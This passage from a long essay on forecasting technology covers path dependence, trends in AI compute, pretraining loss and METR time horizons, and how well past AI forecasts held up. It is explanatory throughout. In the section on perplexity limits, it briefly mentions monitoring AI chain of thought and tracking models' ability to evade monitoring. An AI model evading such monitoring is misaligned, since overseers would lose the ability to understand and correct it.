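The basic urn rarely ends up almost entirely one colour, but many markets end up with one dominant product. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general version, in which the chance of adding a colour can be any function of its current share. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (Franchini and Balzan, 2022) describes a case where each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. If 60% of earlier customers bought product A and a new customer asks three of them at random,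 the chance of buying A is about 65%. A's share therefore tends to grow, which makes the next customer more likely to buy it. With enough customers, one product almost surely takes the whole market.

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a related model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, perhaps because its makers learn from experience. Half the buyers naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

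*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article by Puffert, gives numbers for the model's payoffs. At the start, buyers get 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Once either technology leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who naturally prefer the other get a higher payoff from the leader, so everyone chooses the leader from then on.

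Until then, each buyer raises or lowers A's lead by one, as if by coin toss. Lock-in takes roughly 400 adoptions on average, and either technology is equally likely to win. Uneven preferences change the odds. If B's supporters would switch when A led by more than 10, the formula for random walks gives A about a two-in-three chance of winning. An observer who knows every buyer's preferences but not the order of arrival can be sure that one technology will take over, but can only calculate the odds for each.

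The result reverses under diminishing returns, where popularity makes a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. Buyers then switch to the less popular technology, and in the model each one's share settles at a predictable 50%. The technologies can also share the market if increasing returns level off. So path dependence makes designs unpredictable only in some markets.

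### Why most nuclear reactors use ordinary water

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) used this theory to explain why light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, succeeded. Their main rivals used either gas with graphite or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. But the US Navy's research on submarine reactors had given engineers a head start with light water. By the end of the 31 years Cowan studied, about 70% of reactors used light water, even though many considered the technology inferior.

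Power companies also ordered reactors before they knew the cost. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) describes how two manufacturers sold 14 complete plants at low prices and lost heavily on them. Many buyers took those prices as a guide and ordered more plants without the same protection against rising costs. Reliable cost figures for the earliest plants came only after companies had ordered most of the plants that now exist.

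Hand simulated the contest with an urn that started with four light-water balls and one ball for each rival. In ten runs of 30 draws, light water finished first nine times, but its final share ranged from 28% to 81%. The simulation shows that even a large head start can leave the outcome uncertain, but it doesn't test Cowan's explanation because the four-to-one advantage was arbitrary.

Path dependence does not always leave the total predictable. One reactor design won most of the market, yet the cost of US nuclear power still rose.

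### The objection from foresight

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often lock in to a product that people could have known was worse. They examine Arthur's example, in which technology A has an initial payoff of 10 and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast. Each buyer in turn chooses A, although B would be better for everyone once more than 30 people had adopted it.

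This requires buyers who don't look ahead and a technology that nobody owns. If B had an owner who knew how good it would become, the owner could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. An informed buyer might also choose B because they expected others to. This argument matters for forecasting because if the best product usually wins, someone who can recognise it can predict the winner.

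Their main case is the contest between two home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for about two years. VHS had a larger cassette and could record for longer. A four-hour VHS machine went on sale in the US in 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead didn't decide the contest, and the result might have been foreseeable, since the electronics company RCA had already said publicly that a home recorder needed at least two hours of recording time.

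But RCA knew that longer recordings mattered, and Sony, which knew the technology at least as well, had chosen a smaller cassette. Puffert replies that people usually can't foresee enough about new products, and that lock-in can happen before anyone knows which will turn out best. Reactor buyers were in roughly this position.

Much of the dispute is about whether markets waste opportunities, which is a separate question from whether outsiders can predict the winner. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that weaker forms of path dependence are common. If two designs are equally good, an accident can decide which one wins, so the result is unpredictable even though buyers lose nothing. Their objection is a good reason to study product quality before calling a contest random, but a much weaker reason to expect that anyone can name the winner early.

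### How much a trend reveals about the path

If many paths could produce the same trend, seeing it continue is only weak evidence about which path is under way. Suppose two designs seem equally likely to take over, and the cost trend would continue with 90% probability under the first and 80% under the second. If the trend continues, the probability of the first design rises only from 50% to 53%. If the trend had a 10% chance of continuing under the second design, the same observation would raise the probability of the first to 90%.

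A forecaster who needs to know which design will win should look for evidence that differs between the candidates, such as factory orders or the designs that new engineers are learning. Falling panel prices gave almost no sign that one type of silicon cell was about to replace another, but orders for new production equipment might have. Conversely, learning which design will win does little to improve a trend forecast if every serious candidate would continue the trend.

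### When the total is hard to predict too

Totals lose some of their advantage in predictability when there are few substitute methods. *Technology Forecasting* compares two ways of producing human genomes chosen for many traits at once. The first, repeated embryo selection, requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again. Branwen thinks there is probably only one effective procedure for this, so forecasting embryo selection means forecasting that one step. The second is building a genome from scratch, which several chemical methods might achieve. Branwen bets on the second, although the first had a considerable head start.

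A dominant supplier creates a similar problem. Suppose each of ten equal suppliers has an independent 10% chance of losing a year's production. The industry will probably lose some output, but it is very unlikely to lose all of it. With a single supplier facing the same risk, there is a 10% chance that production stops entirely. The path may be easier to predict than usual, because planners can ask one company what it intends to build. But that company may be wrong about its own schedule, as happened with extreme ultraviolet lithography.

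Physical limits are the hardest to judge, because people often mistake a limit on one method for a limit on the goal, as energy modellers did with solar costs. But the clock speed trend ended despite competition among many chip companies, because leakage and heat affected all their silicon transistors and no other material was ready to replace silicon.

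## AI trends in computing power, prediction error and task length

People have charted several AI trends for years, including the computing power used for AI, how accurately language models predict text, and how long a task they can complete. Clock speed showed that a long-running trend may not continue, so the useful evidence is how well extrapolations of each AI trend matched later data.

### Computing power

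The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the combined computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. It estimates that growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip. Extending the 2023 rate from the start of 2024 to mid-2026 would have produced a forecast about nine times too high, though one year is a very short base for a forecast.

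Growth may have slowed further since 2024. The evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only be a lull before Nvidia's next chips appear in the sales figures.

The rate also depends on what people count. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, an earlier Epoch AI publication, estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but for all existing chips rather than new sales. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported that raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips, had grown 4.6-fold. A forecaster who used raw power to predict how many agents the world could run would have been more than 40% too low after one year.

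Computing power for the largest training runs has grown faster still, by about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, according to Epoch AI. That can't continue forever while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year. Labs have partly made up the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and contributed about a third of the growth in computing power since 2018. It also finds that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that labs may reach around 2027. The leading labs have also increased their share of the world's chips, though that share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

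Meanwhile, the size of the largest training run has become a worse guide to what models can do. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is 5 × 10²⁶. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore took less than a fifth of the computing power of an older and weaker one. This is a problem for laws that define a powerful model by the size of its training run.

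### Prediction error

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The *loss* is its average error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 37% gives a loss of about 1. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.7, so it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

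Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and computing power grow, across many orders of magnitude. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula of this kind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Fitted value |
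|---|---|---|
| N | Number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model | |
| D | Number of tokens in the training data | |
| E | Loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data | 1.69 |
| A, α | How the loss depends on model size | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B, β | How the loss depends on data | 410.7 and 0.28 |

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a lab with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same computing power to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The scaling formula for loss predicts 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla also did better on nearly every test.

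Kaplan and colleagues had advised labs to use most of any extra computing power on a bigger model. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and a dataset 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times larger. Both groups found smooth curves but disagreed about how large to make the model and dataset. Similarly, the chip roadmap correctly predicted line spacing but not the printing method.

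The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best public test of the formula on new data. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a set of internal code, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI might not have published the result if the prediction had missed badly, but it was accurate across four orders of magnitude, a range that few forecasts in any field cover.

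However, a scaling law predicts the loss for a given model and dataset, not when a lab will train that model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, again on internal code kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the first rate and less than five months at the second. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the first line would have drawn on more than three years of data and still been badly wrong within months.

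The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, most likely because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives this explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If he is right, the scaling law could have held throughout while the trend over time broke, because the trend over time depended on which kind of training OpenAI chose to invest in. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same curve as evidence against the common view that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

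Toby Ord suspects instead that the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. The steep line is also based on less than a year of one company's models. It is good evidence that the old rate ended, but much weaker evidence of the new rate.

### Efficiency gains from a few large changes

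Better methods let a lab reach the same loss with less computing power. By one estimate, the computing power needed fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to halving every nine months. Such a steady rate might come from many small improvements that average out, as improvements to the parts of a product do.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed well-known innovations from small models to measure how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others, which they assessed from published work, added less than another tenfold, so the combined gain was less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

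Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Transformers can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so tests on small models had missed most of it. The change that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in the balance between model size and data also helps more at larger scales. With these effects included, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain.

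A single switch to a new design can look like steady progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that the new design is no better than the old one at 10¹⁶ operations, but its advantage triples with every tenfold increase in computing power. If labs increase their computing power tenfold every two years, they will measure a threefold gain in efficiency every two years, even with no new ideas after the switch.

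If much of the gain in efficiency comes from scale, it will slow when growth in computing power slows, so a forecaster who treats efficiency and computing power as independent trends will be too confident. This dependence on scale also weakens the argument that overall trends are safe to forecast because another method can always replace one that stalls. Nobody knows what the trend would have been without the transformer. However, Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from fairly small experiments, and about a factor of three remains unexplained. Their study ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

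### From prediction error to particular abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. A developer could have predicted the largest version's loss without foreseeing that it would be able to add three-digit numbers.

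Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time succeeds on 0.1% of the questions. At 80% per token it succeeds on 11%, and at 95% on 60%. Accuracy per token may therefore have risen steadily while the score jumped. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, many sudden jumps turned into gradual slopes. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on one large benchmark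 appeared under two ways of scoring.

This explains the curves well but only partly answers a planner's question. For someone who wants to know when a model can write a working exploit, a partly correct exploit doesn't count. The smooth quantity helps only if somebody was measuring it in smaller models and knew what level would be enough for a working exploit.

Later work doesn't fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss perform about equally well, and that on some tasks they do no better than chance until the loss falls below a certain level, even when answers can earn partial credit. Loss therefore helps predict abilities, but a forecaster still has to find the threshold for each task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*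 (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases.

OpenAI's predictions also had mixed success. It accurately predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, but its GPT-4 report also describes a test on which larger models had done steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The test asked whether a bet had been sensible, given what was known at the time.

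The same gap exists in 2026. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting more transformative abilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. He adds that he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them.

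### Task length

A more direct approach is to measure what models can do in units that people understand. The evaluation group METR defined the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, regardless of how long the model itself works.

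METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but this hadn't happened. METR then added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on that update, calculates growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

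On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. By early March, METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low.

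Cotra was probably right, but the measurement is too imprecise to prove it. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the old trend, a seven-month doubling time, would have raised the horizon to a little over six hours. That is within the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval was so wide because the test contains few very long tasks, METR had estimated rather than measured the human time for many of them, and the best models were close to solving everything in the set.

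In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can train models far more easily on tasks that a program can check than on tasks that require judgement, so a trend in checkable tasks may not carry over to the others.

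Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, can track progress further because it doesn't depend on timing people. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. It tested several curves on unseen data for this index and three other measures, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. Progress since then has been slightly faster than 14 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so that rate would give 168 a year later, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, about five months ahead of the trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. METR's study of Anthropic also found acceleration. Its main estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards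 Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that abilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research.

These misses are small compared with the errors about thin-film solar or EUV, and most are in the same direction. Someone who simply extended the recent trend would have done well, and somewhat better by assuming it would speed up.

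Toby Ord raised a more basic objection in the interview with Rob Wiblin. Even if the trend in time horizons continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon counts as general intelligence. AI systems have repeatedly gone from poor to nearly perfect scores on a test without becoming generally capable, and there could be one or ten more layers of ability left to master.

The table shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and uses a 2,000-hour working year.

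| Threshold | Doublings needed | Reached if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.8 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One year of work | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Ten years of work | 10.7 | Late 2029 | Spring 2032 |

Someone who trusts the trend can reply that a tenfold mistake about the threshold changes the date by only one or two years. This is a fair answer if general intelligence corresponds to some length of task, but it doesn't help if the tasks don't test the missing abilities. METR's results on judgement suggest that Ord's worry is real. A 50% success rate is also far too low for much paid work.

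### A limit based on perplexity

The choice of measure became a practical question in November and December 2026. In his essay of November 22, Pachocki proposed that AI developers use perplexity, together with other measurements, to set "common limits". No developer would cross the first limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour by some concrete standard. One example he gave was a successor to the programs that monitor a model's chain of thought. He later told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay on November 30. According to The Rupture Brief, they wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

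A limit on the loss is attractive because the loss is a single number that labs already record. The limit would apply however much of the research AI was doing, and it would cover gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit, because it depends only on pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives figures on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

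| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores differ by more than a year of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and scores well below both reasoning models. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

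Kaplan's second objection is that a lab could change the loss without changing the model much, by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test. Comparisons between labs are unreliable even when everyone is honest, because each lab measures the loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75 (invented figures). That gap is larger than OpenAI's whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the models that began solving open problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion, but the two companies would still be measuring loss on different code.

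Kaplan's third objection is that if labs could no longer lower the loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". A limit on the loss would then change how developers build AI because, unlike the chip roadmap's targets, it would restrict one method and leave its main substitute unrestricted.

This is a prediction about labs' behaviour, and no such limit exists to test it. But OpenAI's models improved greatly from 2023 to late 2025 while their pretraining loss hardly changed, which shows that labs can make progress without lowering that loss much. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the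 leading labs, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and the remaining pace could well be higher once labs had a reason to move people and chips out of pretraining.

Halving the pace might still greatly help people who need time for safety work, and Pachocki had asked for perplexity "and other measurements" from the start. So the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan wants to track overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the labs. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays mentions this possibility.

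## Past forecasts of how AI would be built, by whom and how fast

Forecasts of who will build advanced AI, and how, depend mostly on judgement because nobody can extrapolate the answers from a trend. Armstrong and colleagues found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not visibly differ between experts and non-experts. Reputation was also a poor guide to accuracy. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, was wildly inaccurate, although it would have looked like the most reliable estimate at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's methods, was far more perceptive.

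### The designs people expected

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that machines would retrace animal evolution. In *Robot* (1999) he described four generations of robots, about ten years apart, with roughly the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human around 2040. Movement and perception would come first and abstract reasoning last. AI developed in nearly the opposite order. In 2026 models were solving open problems in mathematics, but in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed only by 2027. Moravec's mistake is surprising because he had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers reason than to give them the skills of a one-year-old.

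In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected engineers to scan the brain in great detail and copy its methods, producing good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Today's models use artificial neural networks, an idea that came from the brain, so he was partly right about the general type of design. He was mostly wrong about how engineers would develop it, since nobody built these models from brain scans.

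Around 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a "seed AI", a program that would understand and rewrite its own source code, getting better at rewriting each time. LLMs don't fit this description well, because most of what they can do is stored in billions of numbers that neither people nor the models can read as code. He was closer on what AI would be used for, since AI now does some of the work of building its successors. But it does this by writing software and running experiments for the next training run, which needs an enormous number of chips.

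The philosopher Nick Bostrom hedged more in *Superintelligence* (2014), which compared several routes to superintelligence, including AI, emulating a whole human brain on a computer, genetic enhancement and brain implants. He thought AI would most likely get there first, but gave emulation some chance. He also argued that having several routes made eventual success more likely. His ranking has held up well, but it was much easier to get right than the other forecasts, because "AI" covers almost any program.

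Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, came closest to forecasting how AI would be built. In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), written before the transformer existed, he argued that developers might reach general AI with existing kinds of machine learning and no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He considered this a possibility worth preparing for and chose his research accordingly.

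None of the five described today's combination of LLMs with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which was easier to foresee by March 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) looks back at an article Todd published that month, which forecast that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better agent software would all keep producing gains through 2028. So far they have. This forecast did better than the more imaginative ones, though it partly extended an existing trend, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model six months before the article.

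### Dates derived from hardware

Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates barely depended on how the AI would be designed. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs each second, then extrapolated the falling price of computing to find when a machine could match it. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ calculations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

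Hardware that matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, about 10¹³ calculations per second, arrived earlier than he forecast. Virginia Tech built such a machine for $5.2 million in 2003, and by 2017 a $700 graphics card was about as fast. Neither led to human-level AI. Moravec's estimate is for a brain that already works, whereas an AI system must first be trained. At his rate, a brain performs about 10²² calculations in its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. OpenAI used roughly 30 times as many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 still couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

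Kurzweil made the opposite mistake. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in 2019. A graphics card at about that price performed roughly 10¹⁴, even with the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, so his forecast was about 200 times too high. He had used that forecast to support his prediction of human-level AI in 2029, yet the date now looks much more plausible than it did when he chose it.

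The forecast dates have held up better than the forecast designs, but they are weaker evidence for the method than they appear. Moravec's date of 2040 and Kurzweil's of 2029 haven't arrived yet. Estimates of the brain's computing power also differ by a factor of 2,000, which moves the forecast date by about 22 years if computing power doubles every two years, and the method gives no way to choose between them. Moravec and Kurzweil were right that computing power would matter a great deal, at a time when many AI researchers thought the field was missing a theory instead.

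The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as a third pioneer of this approach. In a blog post at the end of 2011, Legg forecast when human-level AI would arrive, with a distribution whose mean was 2028 and whose peak was 2025, and noted that he had not changed his earlier forecast. He has kept to it since. In November 2026, according to Digg, he said "Minimal AGI" was more likely than not to arrive before 2028, and provisionally put the chance at 65%. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental task that people typically can, which is a lower bar than matching experts.

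Legg's forecast of 2028 has lasted 15 years without revision, which few forecasts about AI have done, and it seemed eccentric for most of that time. But people published many other dates in those years, and the ones that had failed by 2026 get less attention. His forecast could still fail. The definition leaves some room for argument, because current models exceed most people at many mental tasks but fail at others that people find easy.

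### Biological anchors

The most elaborate version of the method is a report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). It asks when someone could afford to train an AI system that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Estimate the brain's computing power. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a very wide range.
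2. Use biology to estimate how much computing power the training would take.
3. Project how quickly better methods will reduce that requirement, how quickly computing will get cheaper and how much developers will be willing to spend.
4. Find the year in which the largest affordable training run becomes big enough.

The second step is the hardest, so Cotra used six estimates, called anchors, and gave each a weight. One assumes that training takes as much computation as a brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. Another uses all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10⁴¹. The other four fall between these two. Three are based on how neural networks learn, and one is based on the size of the human genome. Cotra gave the neural network anchors 65% of the weight, the childhood anchor 5%, and the possibility that none of the six would be enough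 10%.

The median was around 2050. Two years later, Cotra published an update that moved it to about 2040, partly because automating research might be enough for AI to transform the world, even before it could do everything else.

Cotra's least accurate input was probably the rate at which methods improve. She assumed that the computing power needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it halves about every eight months. A thousandfold reduction takes ten halvings, or 20 to 30 years at Cotra's rate and less than seven at Epoch's. This difference alone could explain most of the error, although much of the measured gain came from scale and may not continue at that pace.

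Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other, and that Moravec's attempt should have been a warning. Cotra's defenders could answer that this is why the report spreads its estimate over 17 orders of magnitude. A range that wide does reflect ignorance, but it also makes the date depend largely on the weights, which are a matter of judgement.

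Biological anchors are now mainly of historical interest, because forecasters can measure recent models and mostly do that instead. The model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still estimates how much computing power (adjusted for better methods) a milestone requires, but an earlier version based that requirement on METR's time horizons rather than on the brain. Cotra's own view has changed completely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

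### Olympiad gold and a Millennium problem

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, and in 2021 they looked for something they could bet on. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave at most 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

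Yudkowsky won, but both of them had thought the event unlikely. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky's judgement on this kind of question only about twice as much as the other's. The result is also weak evidence about sudden jumps. Scores on mathematical tests had been rising fast for a couple of years, so someone who expected steady but faster progress would also have predicted gold.

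Most other people's forecasts were further off. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by its AI agents to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had also forecast that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

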